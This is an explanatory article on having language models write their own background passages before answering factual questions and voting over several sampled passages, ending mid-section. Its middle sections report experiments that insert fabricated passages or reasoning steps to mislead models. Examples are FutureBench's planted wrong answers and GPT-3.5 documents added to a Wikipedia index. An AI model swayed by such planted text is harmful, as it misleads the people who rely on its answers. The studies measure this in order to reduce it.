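# Invented background text in factual question answering, and voting over several sampled contexts to reduce wrong answers

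## What self-written background text is, and why several texts are sampled

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training stores many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so it can often answer a factual question without looking anything up. Researchers call these facts *parametric knowledge*. A model may miss a fact when asked for it directly but still produce it while writing a paragraph on the subject. Self-written background text makes use of this by having the model first write a passage about the question, called a *generated context*, and then answer with that passage as part of its input.

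The passage can also lead the model to a wrong answer. It may contain *fabricated content* (commonly called hallucination), meaning statements that are false or that the model made up, and the model easily repeats a false statement as its answer when the statement bears directly on the question. One remedy is to have the model write several passages independently, answer from each, and return the most common answer. The method is meant for *knowledge-intensive questions*, whose answers depend more on a fact about the world than on reasoning.

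### One question, three ways of answering

One such question, quoted as written in a public test collection, is "Where George Lopez was born?" Lopez is an American comedian, and the collection lists Mission Hills, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, as the only correct answer. In *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022) put the question in three ways to a language model with 530 billion weights.

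They first asked the model directly, showing it some example questions with their answers and then the question about Lopez. It answered "San Fernando, California", which is a separate city next to Mission Hills. Answering without any outside document is called *closed-book* question answering, a term that *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) took from school exams.

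The second way was to give the model a *retrieved context*, a passage that a search program picks from a collection of existing documents. The model that answers from a context is called the *reader*, and it may be a separate model or a second call to the same one. With the best-matching passage in the collection, the reader answered "Washington Heights". This result is weak evidence about search in general, because the collection held only the passages that accompanied the training questions and may not have included any about Lopez. A normal *open-book* system, one with access to outside documents, would search all of Wikipedia or the web. For comparison, experimenters often add a *gold context*, a passage that certainly contains the correct answer, to see how well the reader does when the search has succeeded.

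The third way was to have the model write the passage itself. Su and colleagues showed it ten example questions, each with a Wikipedia passage, followed by the new question, and the model continued the pattern by writing a passage for it. In a second call, they gave the model this passage and asked for the answer. A model can choose each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed. This is called *sampling*, and because of it a second run gives a different passage. Eight runs gave the following.

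| Passage | Birthplace in the passage | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Los Angeles | Los Angeles |
| 2 | none, only a birth date and a family move to Los Angeles | Canada |
| 3 | Mission Hills | Mission Hills |
| 4 | San Fernando | San Fernando |
| 5 | a hospital in Inglewood, near Los Angeles | Los Angeles |
| 6 | Mission Hills | Mission Hills |
| 7 | Mission Hills | Mission Hills |
| 8 | none | Castle Hill |

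Mission Hills has three votes, Los Angeles two, and three other places one each. A *majority vote* returns Mission Hills. Strictly, this is a plurality, since the winner has fewer than half the votes, but "majority" is the usual term for both in the literature. The *vote share*, the fraction of answers that agree with the winner, is three eighths.

The passages give Lopez three different fathers (Gregorio, Saul and Anatasio), so at least two are invented. Passages 6 and 7 both lead to the right answer, but in one his parents are immigrants from Tepic in Mexico and in the other both grew up in Texas. At least one of these passages therefore contains fabricated content, which the vote doesn't correct because it counts only the answers. Errors enter both when a passage is written and when it is read. Passage 4 contains a mistake that the reader copied, while passages 2 and 8 give no birthplace,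 so the reader made one up.

### What the vote approximates

Su and colleagues named the procedure *context marginalisation*. In probability theory, to marginalise over an unknown quantity is to average over all the values it might take. The unknown quantity here is the background text. Ideally the model would write every possible context, answer from each one, and weight each answer by how probable its context was:

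P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | context, question) × P(context | question)

There are far too many possible contexts to write out the full sum, so we estimate it by sampling. A passage that the model is twice as likely to write appears about twice as often among the samples, so counting the answers already accounts for the weights. For Mission Hills, the estimate from eight passages is 3/8. With more samples, the estimate gets closer to the true sum.

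However, every probability in that formula comes from the model. P(context | question) is the chance that the model writes a certain passage, not the chance that the passage is true. A very large sample would show which answer the model reaches most often from its own writing, whether or not that answer is correct.

### The question sets and the scoring rule

Studies in this area often use three public collections of questions. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) contains real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains questions by trivia enthusiasts, gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. WebQuestions, the source of the Lopez question, contains questions suggested by Google's search box, with answers that paid crowd workers picked from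 Freebase, a public database of facts.

Most later papers use these sets in the form that Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, gave them: a bare question and a list of accepted answers, with any accompanying document removed. In that form the test sets have 3,610 questions for Natural Questions, 11,313 for TriviaQA and 2,032 for WebQuestions. Lee, Chang and Toutanova also point out a difference that matters when one compares results across the sets. The people behind Natural Questions and WebQuestions did not know the answer when they typed the question. Trivia writers did, and they tend to leave hints. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum, "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz", called his home in Hollywood. (Ozcot.)

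The usual score on all three is *exact match*. A program converts the model's answer and the listed answers to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and counts the model's answer as correct only if it then matches a listed one. If the listed answer is "Mission Hills", the program accepts "The Mission Hills." but rejects "Los Angeles", where Mission Hills is located, and "Mission Hills, Los Angeles", which is also a good answer. The crowd workers for WebQuestions could choose only answers that appeared on the Freebase page, so the listed answer for what James Madison is most famous for is "President of the United States", not writing the Bill of Rights.

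Newer work often drops the rule for these reasons. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider string matching unreliable for factual answers, because the same answer can be written as an alias, an abbreviation or a paraphrase. They give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the prediction, and ask it whether the two answers mean the same thing. Scores from such a judge are not directly comparable with exact-match scores, even on the same questions.

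### Three papers in the autumn of 2022

Three groups proposed, within about two months of each other, that a model write background text before answering a factual question. Until then, closed-book systems had mostly answered questions directly, though at least one earlier project, by Liu and co-workers, had used GPT-3 to write background for commonsense questions.

*Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, September 2022) presented a procedure called generate-then-read. In its simplest form, the user first instructs the model to "Generate a background document to answer the given question", then asks it to refer to that passage and answer. This adds no new information, so it is not obvious why it should beat asking the question directly. Yu, Iter and colleagues' explanation is that writing a document resembles what the model did in training, whereas answering a bare question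 does not.

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) followed in October and made the same point with the example of a closed-book exam. A student asked for the tenth decimal of π has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but may well have memorized the opening digits, and can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the last one. On this view, the model should likewise recite before answering.

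The paper by Su and colleagues also appeared that October. They started from the gap in accuracy between closed-book and open-book systems, and suspected that asking a model questions directly made poor use of the knowledge in its weights. Open-book systems find a passage and then read it. Su and colleagues kept these two stages but had the model write the passage instead of finding it.

The groups differed in how they used more than one text. Yu and colleagues wrote essentially the same sum over contexts as the one above, but their simplest version replaced it with a single document, generated by always choosing the most likely next word. When they generated several documents, they did so to cover more of the subject, and they gave the documents to a smaller reader model trained for the purpose. The other two groups used voting instead. Sun and colleagues took the vote from self-consistency,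 a technique for step-by-step reasoning that one of them, Xuezhi Wang, had introduced with others earlier that year.

They had different reasons for voting. Sun and colleagues argued that a fact usually appears in several places in the training text. The opening of London Bridge by Queen Elizabeth II in March 1973, for example, may appear in an article on the bridge and in another on that month, so quite different recitations can lead to the same correct answer. Su and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of any particular passage, because an error in one passage can carry over into the answer. Sun and colleagues' argument assumes that correct answers converge, while Su and colleagues' concern is met only if wrong answers differ from one another. Voting works well when both assumptions hold. The Lopez question is a fairly good example of both, but it is a single example chosen to illustrate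 the method.

### Why the question is still live

The models of 2022 needed an instruction or a set of examples before they would write background text. The *reasoning models* of 2025 and 2026 write text called a reasoning trace before the final answer by default. Developers built these models with mathematics and programming in mind, where intermediate steps are useful. The models also write traces for simple factual questions, which have no steps to work through, and these traces contain much the same material as the passages about Lopez.

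Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning off, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning trace, deleted the statement that revealed the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts as context with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. This last setup is essentially generate-then-read, and Gekhman and colleagues call what happens inside the trace "generative self-retrieval".

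So the benefit and risk of self-written background text now both occur within a single response. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the benefit to better recall of facts the model has already stored. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning also makes a model get some questions wrong that it answers correctly without reasoning.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found false facts in a large fraction of the reasoning sentences that six open models wrote for TriviaQA questions. Further training rewarded the models for correct final answers, whatever the reasoning contained. Afterwards, the models chose their own earlier false statements more often in multiple-choice tests. The effect was modest and may not carry over to free writing. But an error that training has fixed in the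 weights is more likely to appear in every sample than one caused by a chance choice of words, so voting is less likely to remove it.

A reasoning trace, however long, is a single sample. Facts that come early in it shape what comes later, so an error near the start can carry through to the end. Asking a reasoning model the same question eight times and counting the answers repeats the procedure of 2022, and raises the same central question of which errors sampling several texts removes and which it leaves.

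*Coverage*, which many papers write as pass@k, is the fraction of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. Voting accuracy cannot exceed coverage, because the vote can only return an answer that some sample contains. A *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, so voting cannot correct it. Most questions lie somewhere between these cases. For Lopez, the correct answer won by a single vote. If the two passages without a birthplace had led the reader to Los Angeles instead of Canada and Castle Hill, Los Angeles would have won by four votes to three, and exact match would have counted the question as a failure.

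## How self-written background text helps and harms an answer

A self-written passage can help only if the model has stored facts that it fails to produce when asked, and if the passage brings some of them out. Recent experiments support both conditions. Showing that invented statements in the passage cause wrong answers is harder, and the harm depends a good deal on which statements the model invents.

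### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A model that gives the wrong answer when asked which band made its debut at the Boardwalk club (it was Oasis) may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but be unable to produce it when asked in this direction. Calderon and colleagues devised a test that separates the two cases. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, cut each article off just before the answer, and had 13 models either continue the text or answer a question added at the end. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model was right more than half the time on either task. Then they removed the article and asked four questions about the fact, two in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (who first played there?). They counted a model as *knowing* the fact if it was right more than half the time on each of the four.

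On this test, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall is worst for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% in the popular group and only 63.3% in the obscure one.

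Reasoning closes part of this gap. Among facts they did not know directly, the reasoning models recovered 40 to 65% of those they had encoded, but only 5 to 20% of those they had not. This pattern is expected if the text mainly helps a model find a fact it already has. Working the answer out from other facts is a less likely explanation, because each question needs only a single fact.

By design, a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four, so the definitions account for some of the gap between encoded and known facts. The difference in recovery rates is the more convincing result. The encoding test also shows that the model can produce an answer after reading about a hundred words of background that do not contain it. A self-written passage could plausibly help in the same way, if the model writes roughly what the article would have contained.

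### Meaningless filler and related facts

Extra text before the answer could help by giving the model more computation. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), so more tokens mean more calculation, regardless of their content. Alternatively, the content could matter because related facts help the model recall the one it needs. Gekhman and colleagues tested these explanations separately on Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

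To test the effect of extra computation alone, researchers replaced the model's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

To test whether the model does better in reasoning mode simply because it had more training in that mode, the researchers ran a control in which "Let me think." appeared only once. The model was still in reasoning mode but had much less text to compute over, and it did consistently worse than with the long filler. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. With reasoning it correctly answered 2018, although its trace did little more than restate the question and plan a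 web search. The long filler also produced 2018, while the single sentence led to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined from 4,096 onwards.

To test the effect of the content, Gekhman and colleagues applied the procedure from the example of the tenth king of Nepal to both question sets, again removing whatever gave away the answer, including the model's own answer where that was wrong. The model did considerably better with the remaining facts as context than with filler of the same length. In the Nepal example, the model named the seventh king when given filler. Removing every fact that mentioned the answer reduced the benefit, but the model still did much better than with filler, so leaked answers cannot fully explain the improvement. They call this effect *factual priming*.

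They consider priming the larger of the two effects because filler of any length fell short of real reasoning in coverage over up to 100 samples. For a single answer, the gap was small. With its normal reasoning, the model was right 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, using slightly reduced sets of questions, while filler alone reached 26.2% and 55.4%. So most of the gain in single-answer accuracy may come from computation, while the related facts matter more for reaching answers that the model would otherwise hardly ever give.

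Writing more text does not keep improving answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models answering from memory. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce fabricated answers, and for GPT-5 mini it increased fabrication. This is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' results, since they compared reasoning with no reasoning, not longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. It also does not establish that better reasoning in general reduces factual accuracy. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no comparison under matched conditions showing that a particular change improved reasoning and made factual answers less reliable.

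### Invention that supplies the answer, and invention beside it

One TriviaQA question asks which sitcom star appeared in the film *The Object of My Affection*, and the listed answer is Jennifer Aniston. When Su and colleagues asked their model directly, it answered "Ross Hatley". When the model wrote its own contexts, different contexts led it to answer Jennifer Aniston, Paul Rudd, Christine Baranski or Lisa Kudrow, and the vote selected Aniston.

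The paper gives the answers to this question but not the passages behind them. Rudd did star opposite Aniston, so a passage about him could have been entirely true but unhelpful. Baranski and Kudrow were not in the film. If a passage put Kudrow in the cast, the reader only had to copy an *answer-supplying invention*, a false statement that would answer the question if it were true.

An *incidental invention* is a false statement about something other than the answer, such as the film's release date or the conflicting origins given for George Lopez's parents in the passages about his birthplace. It leaves the right answer available, and a reader can often ignore it. But if true related facts help a model recall the right answer, false ones may lead it towards a wrong one. For example, a passage that places a film in the wrong decade makes the model more likely to name actors from that decade,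 and one that confuses the film with another brings in the other film's cast.

### An audit of reasoning traces

Gekhman and colleagues looked for the harm in reasoning traces that the model had written in the ordinary way. They sampled 100 traces for each question, extracted the facts, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each fact separately with web search. They discarded traces that had no facts or had a fact the checker could not decide. They called a remaining trace *clean* if all its facts were correct and *hallucinated* if at least one was false.

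| Question set | Right answers after clean traces | Right answers after hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The researchers checked 20 of the labels by hand, ten of each kind, and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample. They also told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect when it found no evidence for it, so some true but obscure facts were probably marked incorrect.

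The researchers audited the facts they had extracted for the priming experiment. They probably used the final lists, which no longer contained the statements that gave away the answer. If so, the audit mostly measures the effect of incidental invention. If the lists still contained those statements, part of the gap would be circular, since a trace that states a wrong answer would count as hallucinated because of that answer.

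The larger difficulty is that hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Suppose there are two questions with 100 traces each, and false facts have no effect on the answers. On the easy question, 90 traces are clean, meaning they contain no false facts, and the model is right 90% of the time whether a trace is clean or not. On the hard question, only 10 traces are clean, and the model is right 10% of the time either way. When the traces are pooled, 82 of the 100 clean traces end in a right answer, compared with 18 of the 100 traces with false facts, entirely because of the mix of questions.

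Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces within each question. They kept only questions with at least ten clean and ten hallucinated traces, and dropped any that the model always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of right answers in the hallucinated group against the share in the clean group. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

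If the fitted line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that when the model answers a question correctly after 50% of its clean traces, it answers that question correctly after 42% of its hallucinated ones. That is a noticeable loss, but much smaller than the pooled figures suggest, at least on EntityQuestions, where the pooled share fell by more than half. Even this loss may be somewhat overstated. With as few as ten traces in a group, the measured shares vary a lot by chance, and chance variation on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

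The within-question comparison rules out the difficulty of the question as an explanation. It still cannot prove that the false facts cause the wrong answers, because the researchers compared traces without altering them. The model may mistake a person for a namesake at the start of a run, and that mistake may lead to both the false facts and the wrong answer. Or the model may lean towards a wrong answer first and then invent details to fit it, in which case correcting the details would not fix the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports this second pattern in longer reasoning, under the name of confirmation bias.

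### What happens when researchers insert false text

To show that a text affects a model's answer, an experimenter has to change the text and keep the question the same. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a simple version of this design. The experimenters insert a hint at the beginning of a model's reasoning trace, and the model continues as though it had written the hint itself. They then compare its answer with the one it gives to the same question without the hint. Because only the hint differs, they can attribute a change in the answer to it.

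The largest experiment of this kind is fairly reassuring. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted correct reasoning traces from nine open models at five points, inserted various disturbances, including a fabricated fact, and had the model continue eight times. In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly all the problems. Larger models recovered better, and early insertions did more damage than late ones. Recovery often began with a short expression of doubt such as "wait", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

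All of these were problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model could already solve, so they are limited evidence about factual recall. One problem was to find a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. The fabricated fact was a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. A model can discover that the rule is false by trying it on any number, and can solve the problem without it (the answer is 64). It has no comparable way to work out where a comedian was born, so if it has written the wrong birthplace, it can only consult the same memory again.

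*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) is the closest test for factual questions. It used 3,629 questions about news events, each with a false passage written by Gemini-3-Flash. The passage was nearly always a fluent account that supported one particular wrong answer. In the basic condition, the answering model could use both the passage and its own knowledge, and was told to give the answer it believed correct if the two conflicted. In the Verify condition, it had to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline to answer. The table gives the share of questions on which five models adopted the planted answer, for events before and after their training data ended.

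| Model | Earlier events, basic prompt | Earlier events, Verify | Later events, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |

This is direct evidence that a made-up passage that supplies an answer changes what models answer, and that the effect depends heavily on whether the model knows the fact. GPT-5.1 resisted the false passage more than half the time on events it could have learned about, and hardly ever on later ones. An event's date is only a rough guide to whether a model knows about it, so Lai and Huang also asked every question without a passage. On questions about earlier events that DeepSeek-V3 could not answer without a passage, it adopted the planted answer 91.6% of the time. On those it could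 answer, the rate still works out to about 63%.

This is a problem for self-written text because a model is most likely to invent an answer when it lacks the fact or cannot recall it, which is also when the reader has little basis for rejecting the invention. The comparison is inexact because another model wrote these passages to support a chosen falsehood. A model writing its own background text isn't trying to do that, and will sometimes leave the answer out or get it right. The figures measure how a reader responds to a plausible false answer, not how often self-written text contains one.

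The Verify column matters in practice because generate-then-read prompts also direct the reader to the passage. On earlier events, Verify made every model adopt more false answers, even though it tells the model to check the passage, and most of the new errors replaced correct answers. This seems to be because Verify also gives the passage priority over what the model knows. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions on 902 of the later questions. Giving the passage priority alone made models adopt more false answers, and adding the check made them adopt fewer. On the earlier events, a different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first, recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the answers that Verify had displaced.

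Background text can mislead a model even when everything in it is true. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) used 160 questions that each require three linked facts, and added the correct intermediate answers to the prompt one at a time. Its score for confident error rose from 0.613 with no intermediate answers to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three. The last score could not be distinguished from chance. The rise is small for 160 questions and needs repeating, but it fits the idea that partly complete background makes a model more confident in its answer before it has all the facts it needs.

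### Generated text next to real documents

Earlier studies, using models that are now several generations old, examined what happens when machine-written text turns up among the real documents a system searches. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a background document for each of 1,500 Natural Questions items, using the ordinary generate-then-read instruction and without asking for anything false. They then added these documents to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, where the documents made up 0.02% of the total.

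The best system, which read 100 passages per question, fell from 49.7% to 47.4% exact match, a relative loss of 5%. On questions about Covid-19 news from 2020, the same system fell from 23.6% to 20.1%, or 15%. Systems that searched by keywords lost 35% and 39% on the Covid questions. GPT-3.5 probably had much less information about recent news than about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, so the text it invented was worse. One question was what minimum effectiveness Dr Anthony Fauci hoped for in a vaccine. The correct answer was 70%, but the generated document gave 50% as the level that would satisfy him and 70 to 75% as ideal.

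These losses are net figures, since some of the added documents were correct and may have helped. The readers also had real passages alongside the false ones, unlike a reader given only self-written text. Deliberately false text did far more damage. One system lost 87% of its score when Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 restate a chosen wrong answer in ten different ways.

A few generated documents may affect answers even among many real ones because language models favor generated text. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models one generated and one retrieved passage together, using only questions for which just one of the two led to the right answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 91.3% when the generated passage led to the right answer and 17.7% when the retrieved passage did. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also favored the generated passage. The researchers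 kept the passages nearly equal in length and randomized their order, so neither length nor order can explain the preference.

Agreement with a model's memory cannot be the main reason it favors passages it generated. Tan and colleagues tested this by selecting questions for which the generated passage, the retrieved passage and the model's memory gave three different answers. GPT-3.5 chose the answer from the generated passage in 68% of cases, the one from the retrieved passage in 13%, and the one from memory in less than 1%. Models also favored passages that other models had written, though usually somewhat less strongly.

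Two properties of the generated text explain more of the preference. Generated passages resemble the question more than retrieved ones do, because the model wrote them in reply to it. On TriviaQA, their average word overlap with the question was 0.37, against 0.18 for retrieved passages, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. Generated passages are also complete, whereas a search system usually cuts articles into blocks of about 100 words. When the researchers cut longer generated texts to the same length, the preference weakened. For Llama2-13b, it fell from 0.61 to 0.22 on an index from −1 (always the retrieved answer) to 1 (always the generated answer). Cutting at the end of a sentence instead of in the middle made little difference, so the preference seems to depend on a complete line of thought rather than complete sentences.

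The generate-then-read instruction calls for a passage that restates the question and leads straight to an answer. Such a passage is easy to read correctly, which helps when the content is true, but the same qualities make a false answer persuasive. The newer models in *FutureBench* seem better at resisting false passages. GPT-5.1 rejected many false passages about earlier events, whereas GPT-3.5 almost never answered from memory instead. But the improvement is hard to measure because the two studies used different prompts and questions, and Tan and colleagues' readers always had a second passage to choose.

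### Does truth matter less than relevance?

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict most of this. They used 500 questions from Natural Questions to compare passages from a search system with passages written by three language models. For each passage they measured, among other things, its relevance to the question and whether outside evidence supported its sentences. They then measured how often a reader that used the passage answered correctly.

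| Source of the passage (no examples given to the models) | Supported by evidence | Relevance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search system | 97.8% | 0.75 | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 0.85 | 43.4% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 0.73 | 42.0% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 32.5% |

ChatGPT's passages were less accurate than the retrieved ones but led to more correct answers. Chen and colleagues concluded from this that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes. That is reasonable as a comparison between search and generation, because an accurate passage about the wrong thing doesn't help answer the question. For example, when the question was about precipitation with a high concentration of acids, the search system found a true passage about sleet, and the reader answered "icy rain" instead of "acid rain".

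Chen and colleagues' correlations suggest that factual accuracy matters when the model writes the passage itself. For generated passages, correct answers correlated with factual accuracy (0.15) but had practically no correlation with relevance (−0.02). For retrieved passages, the correlation was stronger for relevance (0.19) than for factual accuracy (0.04). A likely reason for the difference is that most generated passages are already on the subject, so relevance no longer separates good ones from bad ones. In a second task, a dialogue about Wikipedia topics, the corresponding correlations for generated passages were 0.24 for accuracy and 0.09 for relevance.

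All of these correlations are weak. For accuracy, this is partly to be expected, because the measure scores each sentence separately and treats all unsupported sentences alike, whether they concern the answer or a detail. A passage with three incidental errors can therefore score worse than one that gets only the answer wrong.

The difference is clearer in the passages than in the scores. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA wrote a passage that correctly named Billy Hill but got other details wrong, and the reader answered correctly. FLAN-T5 wrote a single sentence that attributed the song to Irving Berlin, and the reader repeated that answer.

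## Generating several different contexts

More passages about "The Glory of Love" would help the reader only if some of them did not name Irving Berlin. The passages therefore have to be accurate but differ enough that a mistake in one does not appear in all the others. These aims conflict, and most of the choices below improve one but weaken the other.

### Choosing examples for the prompt

Su and colleagues start from a collection of training questions, each with its answer and a Wikipedia passage of about 100 words. For a new question, they search this collection for the ten most similar entries. Their search program is a *dense retriever*, which turns texts into lists of numbers (vectors) so that related texts get similar vectors. It uses two copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, one for the new question and one for the stored entries. Each vector has 768 numbers, and the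 score of an entry is

Score(Q, (q, c)) = BERT(Q)ᵀ · BERT(q; c)

Q is the new question, q is a stored question, and c is its passage. The semicolon joins q and c into one text. The program computes the score by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the products. A higher score means a closer match.

The ten best questions go into the prompt with their passages, in increasing order of similarity, so that the closest match comes directly before the new question. Su and colleagues found that this order improved accuracy on all three question sets. They stopped at ten because no more would fit in the model's input.

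The paper includes one such prompt, with eight examples, for the question "Who was President when the first Peanuts cartoon was published?" Su and colleagues stress that the examples show the model what kind of passage to write and are not a source for the answer. None of the eight passages mentions Harry Truman, but two give the date of the first strip, October 2, 1950, which is one of the two facts the model needs. When the training questions are this close to the test question, the method is not quite closed-book, despite its name.

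### Drawing the passages

The model writes k = 8 passages from this one prompt by *nucleus sampling*, also called top-p sampling. At each step, the program ranks the possible next words by probability, keeps the smallest top-ranked group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws a word from that group. Su and colleagues set p to 0.9.

Suppose that after "Lopez was born in" the model gives Los Angeles a probability of 0.40, Mission Hills 0.30, San Fernando 0.15 and Inglewood 0.08, and that many other places share the remaining 0.07. (A real model chooses one token at a time, but the principle is the same.) The first three add up to only 0.85, so the program also keeps Inglewood, which brings the total to 0.93. It then excludes the other places and divides each remaining probability by 0.93 so that they sum to 1, which raises Mission Hills to about 0.32.

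The size of the group changes from word to word. Where the model gives one word a probability of 0.95, only that word is left, and all eight passages will contain it if their text is identical up to that point. The passages therefore vary where the model spreads probability over several words and agree where it puts nearly all of it on one, whether or not that word is right. Because of the trimming, the vote estimates the sum over contexts for the trimmed distribution, not for the model's original distribution.

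### Why the passages come out alike

Eight passages sampled independently from one prompt all come from the same distribution, so if most of that distribution favors one claim, most of the passages will repeat it. Yu and colleagues give an example from WebQuestions, a question about which collection of districts lies east of the Jordan River. The accepted answers are Jordan and the Golan Heights. They sampled ten documents with p = 0.95, and the two they print both begin by calling these districts the West Bank, which is west of the river. The documents then differ only in details such as which countries border the territory.

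True passages also repeat one another. The accepted answers to a question about what type of music Mozart composed include opera, chamber music and ballet. The only one Yu and colleagues counted in the ten sampled documents was "chamber music", which appeared in nine of them.

They measure success by *recall*, the percentage of questions for which at least one document contains an accepted answer. Recall is easy to compute but can be misleading. By their count, all ten documents on the Jordan River question contain the answer "Jordan", presumably because the name of the river is enough for a match. A reader that relied on those documents would answer "the West Bank" instead.

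### Changing the prompt between samples

One way to get different contexts is to vary the instruction. Yu and colleagues asked 30 computer science students to write instructions, and a program scored each attempt on 200 questions so that the students could revise it. The students produced 29 distinct instructions, and the researchers used the best ten. These are mostly small variations, such as "Provide a background document for the given question" and "Generate a Wikipedia document to support the given question."

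The other remedy replaces the instruction with worked examples and changes the examples each time:

1. The model writes one document for every question in the training set. (A search program can supply the documents instead.)
2. GPT-3 turns each question and its document into a vector of 12,288 numbers.
3. A standard procedure called K-means sorts the vectors into K groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. K is the number of documents wanted for each new question.
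4. For each group, the researchers draw five question-document pairs at random and put them in a prompt, followed by the new question. The model writes one document from each prompt, so K groups give K documents.

The examples need not be related to the new question. Su and colleagues instead pick the most relevant examples and use the same ones for all eight passages. The table gives the recall that Yu and colleagues measured with one document and with ten.

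| Method | TriviaQA, 1 / 10 | WebQuestions, 1 / 10 | Natural Questions, 1 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 65.1 / 81.6 | 49.5 / 71.4 | 40.1 / 66.2 |
| Ten different instructions | 65.5 / 81.8 | 50.8 / 72.7 | 40.5 / 66.9 |
| Examples from clusters | 69.6 / 82.9 | 54.5 / 73.3 | 48.0 / 70.9 |

Varying the instruction barely helps. Clustering does better, but its lead over nucleus sampling is 4.5 to 7.9 points with one document and only 1.3 to 4.7 points with ten. Variety cannot explain the lead with one document, which likely arises because worked examples produce better documents than a bare instruction does. When Yu and colleagues drew the five examples from the whole training set instead of from one cluster, recall at ten documents was 0.8 to 1.4 points lower and exact match was about one point lower. Random examples are much simpler to set up and give most of the benefit.

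It is also uncertain how much of this applies to voting. Yu and colleagues gave all ten documents to one trained reader, which can pick out the right answer even if only one document contains it. In a vote, that document would count for only one of the ten votes. More variety reliably raises coverage, but it improves the vote only if it reduces agreement on wrong answers more than agreement on the right one.

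### Reciting by page and paragraph

Sun and colleagues put five examples in the prompt and use the same ones for every question in a set. For TriviaQA, they chose the five questions at random and composed the passages by hand from Wikipedia. The model then writes up to 20 recitations by *top-k sampling*, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely words at each step, however the probability is spread among them. (That k has nothing to do with the number of contexts.)

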